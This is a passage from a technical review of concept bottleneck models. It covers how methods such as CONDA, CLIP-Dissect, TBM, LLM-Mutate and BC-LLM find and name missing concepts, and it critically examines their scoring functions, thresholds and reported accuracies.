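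*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) introduces TextSpan, which comes closer to solving the problem of image variation. TextSpan describes the attention heads in CLIP's image encoder, parallel components that each add a vector to the encoder's final output. It computes the dot product of each candidate description's embedding with a head's output on many images, and chooses the description whose dot product varies most across the images. It then removes that description's direction from the head's outputs and from the remaining candidates, and repeats. A direction along which images hardly differ is therefore never chosen early, however long the vectors are.

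Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the output of each head in the last four layers with its projection onto 60 descriptions, and replaced everything else in the image vector with its average. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.3% to 72.8%. Their pool of 3,498 descriptions, mostly generated by ChatGPT, gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors, regardless of how many descriptions each head used. OpenCBM's tests include no such comparison.

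They also tested whether the descriptions were useful for editing the model. In a dataset that places land and water birds on misleading backgrounds, they switched off the heads whose descriptions were about locations. Accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 47.7% to 72.9%, while switching off random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. This result supports labelling those heads "location", but it doesn't confirm every individual description. Other heads had no clear theme, and Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that the pool may have lacked the right descriptions for some of them.

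A search of this kind can also return words that have little to do with one another. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) uses matching pursuit to describe directions in the weights of CLIP's attention heads, and adds a bonus for candidates that resemble the words already chosen. For one direction, the search returns "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". The bonus makes the description of a single direction easier to read, but it would be unhelpful in a search for missing concepts. A leftover vector may combine several unrelated features, such as stripes and metal, and with the bonus the search would tend to name one of them several times and miss the rest.

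## CONDA: naming new directions by the images they respond to

CONDA (Concept-based Dynamic Adaptation), which Choi and colleagues published in December 2024, is mainly a method for repairing a CBM that has to classify images unlike those it was trained on. To name a new direction, it scores every image on that direction, then looks for the word whose CLIP scores for the same images are most similar. Res-CBM and OpenCBM instead look for text vectors close to the direction, which requires the direction and the words to share one space.

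### Adapting to new images without labels

The problem shows up in Waterbirds, one of the test datasets, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, every waterbird appears on a water background and every landbird on land, while the test images have the opposite pairing. A PCBM's accuracy fell from 97.8% on images with the original pairing to 32.0% on images with the opposite one. This is worse than guessing, because the concepts with the largest weights described the background.

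CONDA has no labels for the new images and no access to the old ones, apart from the mean and covariance of the concept scores for each class. It therefore relies on pseudo-labels, which are another model's predictions used as if they were true labels. These come from two classifiers, one that uses CLIP to match images directly to class names and one that is a linear probe trained on the original data. For each image, CONDA uses the more confident classifier's prediction.

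It then adapts the CBM to one batch of images at a time, in three stages. The first adjusts the existing concept vectors so that each class has roughly the same distribution of concept scores as in training. The second keeps those vectors fixed and retrains the class weights on the pseudo-labels. The third, the residual stage, adds new concept vectors.

### Training the residual directions

The residual stage adds r unnamed vectors of the same form as those in Res-CBM. It trains these vectors and their class weights together and freezes the rest of the model. The quantity to minimise is

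cross-entropy on the pseudo-labels + λ₁ · overlap − λ₂ · coherence

Overlap is the average cosine similarity between the new vectors and the existing concepts, plus the average similarity among the new vectors. The penalty only weakly discourages a new vector from duplicating a concept such as "red", because it averages over the whole bank. If the bank held 100 concepts at right angles to one another, an exact copy of one of them would have an average similarity to the bank of only 0.01. Negative similarities to some concepts can also cancel positive similarities to others. The cross-entropy term gives some further protection, since a copy would add no new information.

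Coherence is a new vector's average score on the k images in the batch that score highest on it. Choi and colleagues adapted this term from Yeh and colleagues' work on completeness. They set k to the batch size divided by twice the number of classes, which gives eight images from each Waterbirds batch of 32. For any eight images, the term is largest when the vector points towards their average, so it favours directions whose top images resemble one another. However, it doesn't reward a vector for giving the other images lower scores. CLIP's image vectors have a large part in common, and a vector that points along this shared part scores high on every image.

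CONDA trains each new vector without using any words and looks for a name only afterwards, so there may be no word that fits the vector. Res-CBM instead pulls each new vector towards its bank of candidate concepts during training.

Choi and colleagues found that accuracy improved as they added vectors, up to r = 5, then levelled off. They suggest stopping when a new vector has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one already added.

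### Comparing two lists of scores

The naming step has four parts:

1. Compute the dot product of the new direction with every image vector. This gives a list with one score per image.
2. With a separate CLIP model, score every image against every candidate text. This gives another list of the same length for each candidate.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the direction's list and each candidate's list.
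4. Take the candidate with the highest similarity, and accept it as the name only if the similarity is above 0.8.

The candidates are the names already in the concept bank and words from ConceptNet. If a direction scores high on images of roses and cacti and low on images of tulips, CLIP's scores for "thorns" should follow the same pattern.

The comparison works even if the direction does not lie in CLIP's own space, because both lists have one entry per image, whatever the dimension of the space. On Waterbirds, the new directions have 768 entries and the text vectors of the CLIP model used for naming have 512, so their dot product is undefined. The image encoder and the CLIP model can still score the same photographs. The image encoder does not need a matching text encoder, so this step could name directions in any image network.

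The naming still depends on how well CLIP scores the images. One of the datasets contains microscope slides of lymph nodes. Choi and colleagues use an image encoder trained on medical data for this dataset, but their naming step uses a general CLIP model, whose scores for specialist terms are less reliable.

The method also needs images in which the concepts a direction might represent don't always appear together. In the shifted Waterbirds images, every waterbird is on land and every landbird is on water. A direction that responds to waterbirds and one that responds to land would produce similar lists, so the comparison could easily lead to the wrong name. Nearest-vector naming avoids this problem because it uses no images.

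### The original score in CLIP-Dissect

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) introduced this way of naming to describe individual neurons in image networks. Its candidates were usually the 20,000 most common English words. Its preferred score, soft weighted pointwise mutual information (SoftWPMI), uses two quantities for each image x.

The first, p(t|x), is the probability that CLIP assigns to candidate t when it must choose among all the candidates. The second, m(x), expresses how likely the image is to be an example of what the neuron detects. It falls from 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most to 0.97 for the 100th, and is 0 for all the others. The fit of a candidate is the sum over all images

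fit(t) = Σ log(1 − m(x) · (1 − p(t|x)))

An image outside the top 100 contributes log 1 = 0 to the fit. If CLIP gives the word almost no probability on an image, the fit falls by about 6.2 for the top image and about 3.5 for the 100th. These limits prevent a single odd image from ruling out a good name.

The final score corrects for words that fit everything:

score(t) = fit(t) − log(average of exp(fit(t)) over all neurons in the layer)

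When a general word such as "animal" fits the top images of many neurons, the second term is large and the word's score is low. CONDA's cosine does not correct for general words in this way. It also uses every image, including the many to which a direction hardly responds.

Oikarinen and Weng tested both kinds of score on the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, where the correct name of each neuron is the name of its class. With ImageNet photographs and the 1,000 class names as candidates, SoftWPMI chose the right name for 95.0% of the neurons and plain cosine for 15.9%. Averaged over four sets of images, the figures were 76.8% and 10.4%. They suggest that cosine gives too much weight to images that do not strongly activate the neuron. Cosine adequately described only one of the eight neurons they tested from inside the network.

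These results are a serious concern for CONDA, although they may not carry over exactly. An output neuron responds strongly to one class in a thousand, while a residual direction may vary more smoothly across images. If so, the images that score weakly would be more informative.

CONDA could not adopt SoftWPMI unchanged either, because the correction needs many units to compare. With only five directions, no score can exceed log 5, or about 1.6. Any word that fitted one direction much better than the other four would score close to this limit, even if it fitted that direction badly. Including the model's existing concept vectors in the comparison would help.

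Accuracy also depends on the choice of images. When Oikarinen and Weng used the small CIFAR-100 photographs, SoftWPMI's accuracy fell to 46.2%. It still named the exact species for 22 of 59 bird neurons, even though CIFAR-100 has no bird classes, so a correct name doesn't always require an image of the thing it names. A neuron for the little blue heron apparently responds to pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs much as CLIP's score for "little blue heron" does.

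### Acceptance thresholds

A naming search always returns some word, so without a minimum score the user can't tell when no word fits. Choi and colleagues introduced the minimum of 0.8 to reduce noise in the names, but they did not calibrate it against people's judgments.

Oikarinen and Weng did calibrate their SoftWPMI threshold. Two evaluators looked at the ten most activating images for each of 500 neurons and scored the neuron's name 1 if it matched, 0.5 if it might and 0 if it didn't. The average score was 0.655. Oikarinen and Weng then set the threshold at 0.16, the lowest value at which the accepted names averaged at least 0.75. Names at or below it averaged 0.53. Between 70% and 78% of the neurons passed, depending on the network. The threshold separates better names from worse ones, but many accepted names are still doubtful.

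The limits of 0.16 and 0.8 are not comparable because they apply to different scores. The scores should be compared by how well they track the quality of the name, and a plain cosine has a specific weakness in this respect.

### What a cosine above 0.8 means

The following numbers are an illustration, not a finding from the CONDA experiments. Suppose a direction gives three images the scores (5, 6, 7), and CLIP scores the same images against two candidate words:

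| Candidate | CLIP's scores | Cosine with (5, 6, 7) | Correlation with (5, 6, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | (0.20, 0.22, 0.24) | 0.998 | +1 |
| Word B | (0.24, 0.22, 0.20) | 0.978 | −1 |

Word A matches the direction perfectly, and word B ranks the images in the opposite order. Both pass a threshold of 0.8, so the method would accept word B if word A were missing from the candidate list.

The reason is that all the scores are positive and vary little compared with their average. Let the direction's scores have mean a and standard deviation s, let the candidate's scores have mean b and standard deviation d, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then

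cosine = (a·b + ρ·s·d) / (√(a² + s²) · √(b² + d²))

Only the term ρ·s·d depends on whether the two lists rise and fall together. In the example, a·b is 1.32 and s·d is 0.013, so the correlation has almost no effect.

The next table applies the formula to a candidate whose CLIP scores have a mean of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Each row describes a direction by the standard deviation of its scores divided by their mean.

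| Ratio for the direction (s/a) | Cosine if ρ = +1 | Cosine if ρ = 0 | Cosine if ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The threshold accepts any candidate with these CLIP scores when the ratio is 0.5, even one with the opposite pattern, but rejects a perfect match when the ratio is 1. For scores like these, the threshold of 0.8 mostly tests whether the direction's scores are large compared with their spread, which has little to do with the name.

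The ranking of candidates is more reliable than the threshold because it only compares words with each other. But it favours words whose CLIP scores vary more. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 and two words both have a mean CLIP score of 0.22. A word with a correlation of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.02 gets a cosine of 0.915, so it ranks above a word with a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.01, which gets 0.912.

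Subtracting each list's mean before taking the cosine solves the problem, because the result is the Pearson correlation. Label-free CBM already does this when it compares its units with CLIP's scores.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, demonstrated the weakness in a real model, a CBM trained on the bird dataset with labelled attributes. They measured how well different scores separate the correct names of the model's concept units from incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Cosine reached 0.90, but it fell to 0.04 when they added 1 to every activation, which does not change what a unit detects. The other scores stayed the same. The researchers explain that when a unit's average activation is high, cosine matches it to very general concepts that are nearly always present.

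### Feathers, wings and beak

On Waterbirds, Choi and colleagues started with a bank of concepts for nature, colours and textures, but none for birds. They added five residual directions, and the naming step linked three of them to "feathers", "wings" and "beak". They conclude that the residual stage can capture concepts the bank missed. This is plausible, since a model that has to ignore the background needs information about the bird.

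However, the candidate list made such names likely. ConceptNet has no useful entries for "waterbird" or "landbird", so Choi and colleagues looked up "bird", "water" and "land". A list built from "bird" will include a bird's body parts, but it is less likely to include "webbed feet" or "hooked beak", which would better distinguish the classes.

Every image in the dataset shows a bird, and nearly every bird has visible feathers, wings and a beak, so the presence of feathers cannot separate waterbirds from landbirds. The direction may respond to how the feathers look or how much of the image they fill, but the name "feathers" describes neither. An uncentred cosine also favours general concepts like "feathers" that are present in nearly every image. Reporting the correlation for each name would show whether the three names reflect a matching pattern or just a high average score.

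The pseudo-labels add further uncertainty. On the shifted images, matching images to class names with CLIP was 61.1% accurate and the linear probe was 54.1% accurate, so many of the labels used to train the directions were probably wrong. The probe was trained on images whose background indicated the class. A residual direction could therefore partly reproduce the probe's reliance on the background, even though its name refers to the bird.

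Choi and colleagues also varied the number of residual directions on Waterbirds, using a PCBM with CLIP text vectors. The accuracy gain was largest at r = 5, but the cosine between the directions and their names peaked at r = 4. They interpret the drop after r = 4 as a loss of interpretability and suggest that users consider both values when deciding how many directions to use. The advice is sensible, but this cosine is the same score that selected the names, computed on the same images. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng recommend evaluating names on images that were not used to choose them.

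### How much the residual stage adds

With all three stages, CONDA raised the PCBM's accuracy on the shifted Waterbirds images from 32.0% to 60.7%. This is close to the 61.1% that CLIP scored by direct matching, one of the two sources of pseudo-labels. When Choi and colleagues used the true labels instead, accuracy reached 95.4%, so the quality of the pseudo-labels limited the model far more than a shortage of concepts did.

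Part of the improvement comes from a new dependence on the background. After adaptation, concepts related to land counted in favour of "waterbird". This helps on the shifted images, where waterbirds always appear on land, but would cause errors if the backgrounds changed back.

Choi and colleagues applied the stages separately to find out which ones matter. When the backgrounds had changed, the residual stage helped, but adapting the classifier alone, which gives new weights to the existing concepts, often did about as well as all three stages together, and sometimes better. When the images were noisy or blurred, adjusting the existing concept vectors alone beat the full method.

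They also directly compared models with and without the residual stage. The table shows accuracy in per cent on Metashift, where cats and dogs appear in new surroundings, and on CIFAR-10 with added noise.

| Dataset | Average, first two stages | Average, all three | Worst class, first two stages | Worst class, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metashift | 93.96 | 94.57 | 91.61 | 93.25 |
| CIFAR-10 with noise | 81.89 | 82.27 | 64.63 | 66.54 |

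The average gain on Metashift is about three of the 541 test images. The gains for the worst class are larger, at 1.6 and 1.9 points. Like the unnamed layer of a PCBM-h, the residual directions mostly changed low-confidence predictions. Even perfectly accurate names for these directions would explain only a small part of the accuracy that CONDA restores.

Adaptation can also reduce accuracy. When the Metashift images contained heavy noise as well as new surroundings, CLIP's direct matching fell to 70.5% accuracy, and the first two stages of CONDA lowered the PCBM's accuracy from 89.0% to 67.6%. A residual direction trained on such poor labels would learn the labelling errors, and the naming step might output them as a missing concept.

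### Later work on scoring functions

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng later compared 18 scoring functions more systematically, using two checks that start from a correct name for a unit. One check randomly deletes half of the name's positive labels, as if the name were too narrow. The other doubles the number of positive labels at random, as if the name were too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five functions passed: Pearson correlation, cosine, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

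Some common scores failed because they are based on only part of the evidence. Suppose a unit responds to dogs and cats. If people check only its most activating images, "animal" seems as good a name as "pet", because both describe every image. They would need to see images of other animals, which the unit does not respond to, to tell that "pet" is the better name.

Of the scores tested on units whose true function was known, Pearson correlation best separated correct from incorrect names, with an average of 0.88. Cosine followed with 0.87, and the mutual-information score that SoftWPMI developed from reached 0.80.

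Cosine similarity did well in the later study and poorly in *CLIP-Dissect*, but the two studies used different inputs. In the later study, most activations were close to zero and the concept labels were mainly zeros and ones, so the averages were small. *CLIP-Dissect* used raw CLIP scores, which are far from zero for every image. CONDA also uses raw CLIP scores, so switching to Pearson correlation would be a simple improvement.

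Even a good scoring function can choose the wrong name if there are too few images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on this error. If the score is the share of images on which a unit and a concept agree, then with probability 1 − δ the measured score of every candidate is within

√(ln(2K/δ) / 2N)

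of its true value, where K is the number of candidates and N the number of randomly sampled images. For 200 candidates and the 2,897 images that Choi and colleagues list for Waterbirds, the limit is 0.039 at δ = 0.05. With 20,000 candidates it rises only to 0.048, so a much longer list adds little sampling error.

Rare concepts are harder to name. The AUROC score is the chance that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. If the concept appears in 1% of images and the list has 200 candidates, the same calculation gives a margin of 0.40 for AUROC, which is wide enough that it could hide large differences between names.

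These limits cover only sampling error, not mistakes in CLIP's scores. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng also propose repeating the naming on resampled sets of images and reporting a set of possible names instead of one. For CONDA, this could show whether "feathers", "wings" and "beak" are distinct results or interchangeable labels for similar directions.

Other papers keep the original score or change the steps around it. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses SoftWPMI to name units and measure how interpretable they are. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) selects neurons whose most activating images show a consistent pattern, then removes irrelevant background from those images before comparing them with text. It keeps two names for each group of similar images because one neuron may respond to several things. Removing the background would be particularly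 useful on Waterbirds, where the background is the main source of confusion.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, handle shifted data with a fixed, labelled list of concepts, which avoids the naming problem. They train a CBM on original images with concept labels and new images without them. They point out that, unlike with CONDA, they can directly measure how accurately the model predicts concepts. However, the model cannot add a concept that the new images require but the list lacks.

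## Asking a language model what the current concepts miss

A search through a candidate bank can only return phrases already in the bank. A language model can write new ones, and since 2023 researchers have prompted language models with evidence of what a classifier gets wrong. Label-free CBM and LaBo generated their one-off lists without such evidence. Because a language model nearly always suggests something plausible, methods that use such evidence also need to test whether each suggestion helps.

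### Prompts built from misclassified texts

In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) introduced the Text Bottleneck Model (TBM), an early version of this loop that classifies text. Suppose it predicts the star ratings of restaurant reviews from two concepts, "atmosphere" and "food quality". One reviewer praises both but complains about the short menu, and gives three stars. Another praises everything, including the choice of dishes, and gives five. Both reviews score +1 on both concepts, so the model cannot distinguish them.

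A TBM starts with no concepts and runs 30 rounds of four steps:

1. Find training texts whose neighbours, the texts with the most similar concept scores, have large prediction errors. Take the 20 worst cases.
2. Give GPT-4 these texts with their labels, along with the concepts accepted and rejected so far, and ask for a concept that separates the labels. For the two reviews, it might propose "menu variety".
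3. Have GPT-4 answer a question about the new concept for every text, and convert the answers to numbers, such as +1 for a wide variety and −1 for a narrow one.
4. Retrain the linear classifier with the new concept, and keep the concept if performance on 100 random training texts improves by more than a set amount.

With 250 training texts per dataset, the TBM averaged 89.6% accuracy on three sentiment datasets, close to the 90.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. On six other tasks, the TBM averaged 74.5% and GPT-3.5 averaged 82.3%. The gap was widest for fake news, where the TBM scored 75.5% and GPT-3.5 scored 95.0%. Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment divides easily into independent parts, while judging a news story may require combining facts, such as what it claims and when.

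Three of the researchers also reviewed the concepts for six of the datasets. They found that only 1% were irrelevant to the task, but 25% were redundant and 15% restated the label. In five repeated runs on restaurant reviews, the two most accurate models both contained concepts that restated the label, such as "overall restaurant quality". Such concepts do well on the test in step 4 because they are close to the rating being predicted.

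That test is also easy to pass by luck. Suppose a useless concept changes the predictions for ten of the 100 texts, and each change is equally likely to correct an error or cause one. The concept then has a 38% chance of correcting more errors than it causes, which would raise accuracy by at least two points. The 100 texts also belong to the training set, so the classifier has already been fitted to them. When Ludan and colleagues reduced the training set to 50 reviews, performance improved until the model had about five concepts, then declined. One of these models included "menu misrepresentation", a concept that none of the five runs on the full training set produced.

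The datasets are small because GPT-4 must read every text again for each new concept, which makes the queries expensive. *ClinStructor* (2025), which extracts features from clinical notes in a single step, criticises the TBM for this.

### Telling GPT-4 which classes CLIP confuses

For images, *LLMs as Visual Explainers* (Han, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) used a similar loop to improve the descriptions that CLIP matches to each class. Each class starts with 30 descriptions, and its score for an image is their average CLIP similarity to that image. In each of ten rounds, the method identifies the classes CLIP confuses and lists them in the prompt. A wrong class counts as confusing if its similarity is more than 0.9 times that of the right class, so near misses are included as well as errors.

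GPT-4 then replaces the 15 least useful descriptions of each class. It writes several alternative lists and one that combines their best parts. The method keeps the list that gives the highest accuracy on labelled images. Later prompts include a record of earlier changes that helped or hurt accuracy.

Accuracy averaged 68.1% across nine datasets, compared with 61.7% for CLIP with class names alone and 64.6% for the best one-off descriptions. On the bird dataset, it rose from 52.3% to 56.1%.

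The feedback accounts for only part of this gain. In a separate test on the flower dataset, the full method reached 71.3%, compared with 68.3% for a version without feedback and 63.6% for class names alone. GPT-4 already has a good deal of information about named flowers, so it can write useful descriptions without feedback on what CLIP confuses.

### Evolutionary search without class names

*Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models* (Chiquier, Mall and Vondrick, 2024) describes LLM-Mutate, an evolutionary search in which the language model, Llama 2, receives neither images nor class names. At each step, the model gets up to ten earlier lists of attributes for a class, sorted from worst to best, and writes a new one. CLIP scores the images on the new list, and the search keeps the list if it lowers the classification error.

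The search first separates each class from all the others, including unrelated ones, so it starts by finding what kind of thing the class is. It then looks for differences between similar species. For the greenleaf manzanita, a shrub, the early lists included "dark green leaves", but the final list did not mention green because the other manzanitas have green leaves too.

The table shows percentage accuracy on five families of species and on two sets of invented objects, which an image generator drew from meaningless words.

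| Method | Lichens | Wrasses | Wild ryes | Manzanitas | Bulrushes | Invented objects 1 | Invented objects 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with class names | 23.3 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 38.7 | 38.8 |
| Class names and GPT-3 descriptions | 30.0 | 34.0 | 36.0 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 28.8 | 36.8 |
| LLM-Mutate, one earlier list | 31.6 | 24.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 22.0 | 50.3 | 47.8 |
| LLM-Mutate, ten earlier lists | 48.3 | 44.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 42.0 | 79.2 | 59.4 |

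Feedback matters much more here than in the work of Han and colleagues, because without class names the language model has little other information to use. Accuracy on the five families averaged 50% with ten earlier lists in the prompt and 32% with one. But the results for single families are imprecise. The accuracies rise in steps that suggest test sets of only 50 or 60 images. With 50 images, an accuracy of 58% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

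The search also rewards any phrase that separates the training images, whether or not it describes the class. Squirreltail was the only wild rye in its family that commonly grows in dry habitats, and the search ended with the names of desert plants as its attributes. Chiquier and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a user can read the list and notice that the classifier relies on the background, but a user who took the list as a description of squirreltail would be badly misled.

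Correcting one error can also cause others. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024), GPT-4o received a misclassified image with its main concepts and their weights, and suggested new weights. The changes were often so large that the bottleneck model began to misclassify images it had classified correctly. A revision therefore needs to be tested on examples other than those that prompted it.

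### How BC-LLM revises a list

BC-LLM, the method of Feng and colleagues, builds such a test into every revision. They first posted it in 2024 and revised it in December 2025. The model has a fixed number of concepts K, often about five, and each is a yes-or-no question such as "Does the note mention the patient smoking?" The method works as follows:

1. **Extract keyphrases.** A language model describes each input in phrases of at most two words, such as "red head", and adds synonyms and more general terms. A first classifier finds the phrases that best predict the label, and the language model turns these into K starting concepts.
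2. **Drop one concept.** Remove it from the list and draw a random half of the data, called S.
3. **Fit a keyphrase model.** Using only S, predict the label from the remaining K − 1 concepts and all the keyphrases together. A penalty applies to the weights of the keyphrases but not to those of the concepts, so a keyphrase gets a large weight mainly for information that the concepts lack.
4. **Ask for replacements.** Give the language model the highest-weighted keyphrases and the remaining concepts, and ask for about ten candidates.
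5. **Annotate.** The language model answers all the candidate questions for every input with 1 or 0, or with a probability if it is unsure.
6. **Accept or reject.** Compare a candidate with the dropped concept on R, the half of the data that played no part in the proposal.

Steps 2 to 6 then repeat for the next concept. One cycle covers all K concepts, and the experiments use T = 5 cycles.

In the flower example, suppose the remaining concepts are "red" and "flower". The keyphrases "sharp spines" and "prickly stem" would help separate roses from tulips, so they would get large weights, and the language model might propose "Does the plant have thorns?" The prompt rules out questions that join two concepts, questions with nearly the same answer for every input, and close duplicates of existing concepts.

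Unlike a TBM, which only adds concepts, BC-LLM can later replace any of them. It also summarises half of the data through the keyphrases, while a TBM's prompt fits about 20 texts.

### The acceptance ratio

BC-LLM accepts a single candidate with probability

α = min(1, p(y_R | y_S, new list) / p(y_R | y_S, current list))

Here y_S and y_R are the labels in the two halves. The numerator is the probability that a model with the new concept, after learning from S, assigns to the true labels in R. The denominator is the same probability for the current list. Both average over all class weights plausible given S, so a concept gets little credit for weights that fit only by chance.

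Suppose R contains 100 images, and the current list typically gives the right class a probability of 0.60. If a candidate raises this probability to 0.61, BC-LLM always accepts it. If a candidate lowers the probability to 0.59, BC-LLM accepts it with probability (0.59/0.60)¹⁰⁰, or about 19%. If a candidate lowers it to 0.50, the chance of acceptance is about one in 80 million.

BC-LLM deliberately accepts a slightly worse concept now and then, so that the search can leave a dead end and produce a sample of good lists rather than a single best one. The share of these lists that contain a concept shows how strongly the data favour it. When the language model proposes several candidates, BC-LLM first picks one at random, favouring those that fit R well, and adjusts the ratio to account for this choice.

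The ratio comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a probability distribution. Its general form is

[P(new | all data) · Q(current)] / [P(current | all data) · Q(new)]

where P is the probability of a list given the data and Q is the probability that the language model proposes a concept. Feng and colleagues compare three choices of what the language model receives:

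- **No data.** Q then reflects only the model's prior beliefs. The ratio compares how well the lists fit all the data, so it rejects bad concepts, but most proposals are irrelevant and waste queries.
- **All the data.** If the language model reasoned perfectly, Q would match P and everything would cancel. The ratio is then always 1, so the method accepts every proposal, including the mistakes of a model that does not reason perfectly.
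- **Half the data.** The evidence from S has already shaped the proposal and cancels out. What remains is the fit to R, which gives the formula for α.

A concept that reflects a coincidence in S is therefore unlikely to be kept, because the same coincidence would have to appear in R. BC-LLM draws a new split for each update, so every example eventually influences some proposals. An unbiased measure of accuracy therefore still requires a separate test set, which Feng and colleagues use.

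### What the convergence theorem assumes

Feng and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples grows, the sampler's long-run distribution puts nearly all its probability on the best set of K concepts. "Best" means the set whose answers predict the labels most accurately with ideal weights. The result does not require the language model to have consistent beliefs, but it does have other conditions. In plain words, the main ones are:

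- The examples are independent and come from the same distribution.
- One set of concepts predicts better than every other set by a fixed margin.
- Whatever concepts are currently on the list, there is a concept from the best set that would be the best replacement, and the language model proposes it with at least some minimum probability.
- The number of different concepts that the language model might propose does not grow too fast with the amount of data.
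- No concept in a set merely duplicates the others, and the ideal weights stay within a limit.

The third condition assumes much of what a user would like the theorem to guarantee. If the language model never proposes thorns as a concept, more data will not add it. The condition also fails for the odd-or-even labels described earlier. Near-synonyms can violate the second condition, since "smokes now" and "has ever smoked" may predict almost equally well. The theorem assumes the sampler runs forever, while the experiments stop after about 25 updates.

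BC-LLM also treats the concept whose answers predict best as the best concept, even if those answers are wrong. For example, if a language model answers a question about thorns based on the shape of the petals, BC-LLM can still accept "thorns" as the missing concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which uses artificial images of robots, shows how unreliable the answers can be. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly answered whether a robot had knees for 50% of the robots, compared with 80% for an expert.

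### Birds within a family

Feng and colleagues divided the bird dataset into 37 tasks, each requiring the species of one family to be told apart. They described the prediction target to the language model only as "Y", so it could not use prior knowledge of named species. The table shows average accuracy in per cent with two language models.

| Model | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
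| BC-LLM | 68.0 | 66.5 |
| One-off concepts based on keyphrases | 64.0 | 58.3 |
| Loop that adds concepts from misclassified images | 53.8 | 64.0 |
| 312 attributes labelled by people | 65.8 | not tested |
| Label-free CBM's 370 concepts, with GPT-4o-mini's answers | 55.5 | not tested |
| ResNet50 with a retrained last layer | 66.4 | not tested |

BC-LLM was the most accurate in both columns, even compared with an ordinary network, but the differences are uncertain. With GPT-4o-mini, its interval runs from 61.4% to 74.7%, which includes the averages of three of the five alternatives. Comparing the methods task by task would be more informative, because some families are harder than others for every method.

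The simpler loop gained ten points when Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced GPT-4o-mini, and BC-LLM's lead over it shrank from 14 points to 2.5. Much of BC-LLM's apparent advantage therefore depends on the language model. Both language models are small ones from 2024, and a stronger one might reduce the lead further.

More training images made the concepts more specific. With a third of the images, the lists for buntings included vague concepts such as "sharp beaks", which fit every bunting. With all the images, the lists consisted mostly of features that distinguish the species.

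### Clinical notes with a known answer

Feng and colleagues ran a simulation to test whether BC-LLM finds the right concepts. They took real hospital notes and generated an artificial outcome from five facts about each patient: alcohol use, smoking, drug use, unemployment and retirement. They did not tell the language model what the outcome meant. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model given the five true concepts, and it recovered more of these concepts than the other methods did.

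This is stronger evidence than accuracy on the birds, because the correct names are known. But the test favours BC-LLM, because five yes-or-no questions produced the outcome and BC-LLM searches for questions of that kind. The criterion for a match was also fairly generous. Two concepts matched if their answers had a correlation above 0.5, and the researchers checked by hand that the pairs were closely related. BC-LLM often could not single out one version of the smoking question, so it spread its probability over several, which is sensible.

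### Readmission after heart failure

In the hospital study, a data science team already had a model that used laboratory values and other tabular records to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. BC-LLM added four concepts from the clinical notes. Feng and colleagues ran it on data from 1,000 patients and tested the resulting model on 500 others.

Feng and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the AUROC score described earlier, for each patient's predicted risk. The original model scored 0.60 and BC-LLM's revision scored 0.64. The two other ways of adding concepts with a language model both scored 0.59. They call the improvement substantial, but the 95% interval for BC-LLM's score, 0.58 to 0.70, includes the original model's score. An AUC of 0.64 is also modest, since guessing scores 0.5.

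Four clinicians rated how relevant each concept was to readmission, from 1 to 3, without knowing which method had produced it. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, while those of the other methods, including the original model's features, averaged at most 2.1. After learning which concepts were BC-LLM's, the clinicians noted that facts such as substance dependence rarely appear in tabular records. They also saw a practical use for some concepts. For example, a hospital can make sure patients leave with a follow-up appointment.

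The ratings show that BC-LLM's concepts make sense to doctors. They are weaker evidence that the concepts account for the gain in AUC, because a language model trained on medical writing should be good at producing medically plausible questions. Some concepts were vague, such as "complex medical history", which appeared in 59% of the sampled lists.

### The cost of open-ended search

Feng and colleagues estimate that about K × T concepts need annotating, or 25 if both are five, compared with hundreds or thousands for a fixed list. They count each batch of ten candidates as one concept because a single query per input covers the whole batch. Counting every question separately gives 250 per input.

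The reduction in queries therefore depends on the size of the alternative concept list. In batches of ten, a list of 370 concepts would take 37 queries per input, not many more than 25. LaBo's 10,000 concepts would take 1,000, but LaBo avoids these queries by scoring concepts with CLIP. In the hospital study, with K = 4 and T = 5, the annotations alone take about 20,000 queries for 1,000 patients.

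The finished model also needs a language model to answer its questions about each new input. Since BC-LLM averages predictions from about 20 sampled lists, the language model may have to answer many more than K questions, and a user may have to read more than K concepts.

### Classifying from captions

In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) use a model, CaBM, that turns each image into text, classifies the text and only then looks for concepts, so they don't ask for concepts at all.

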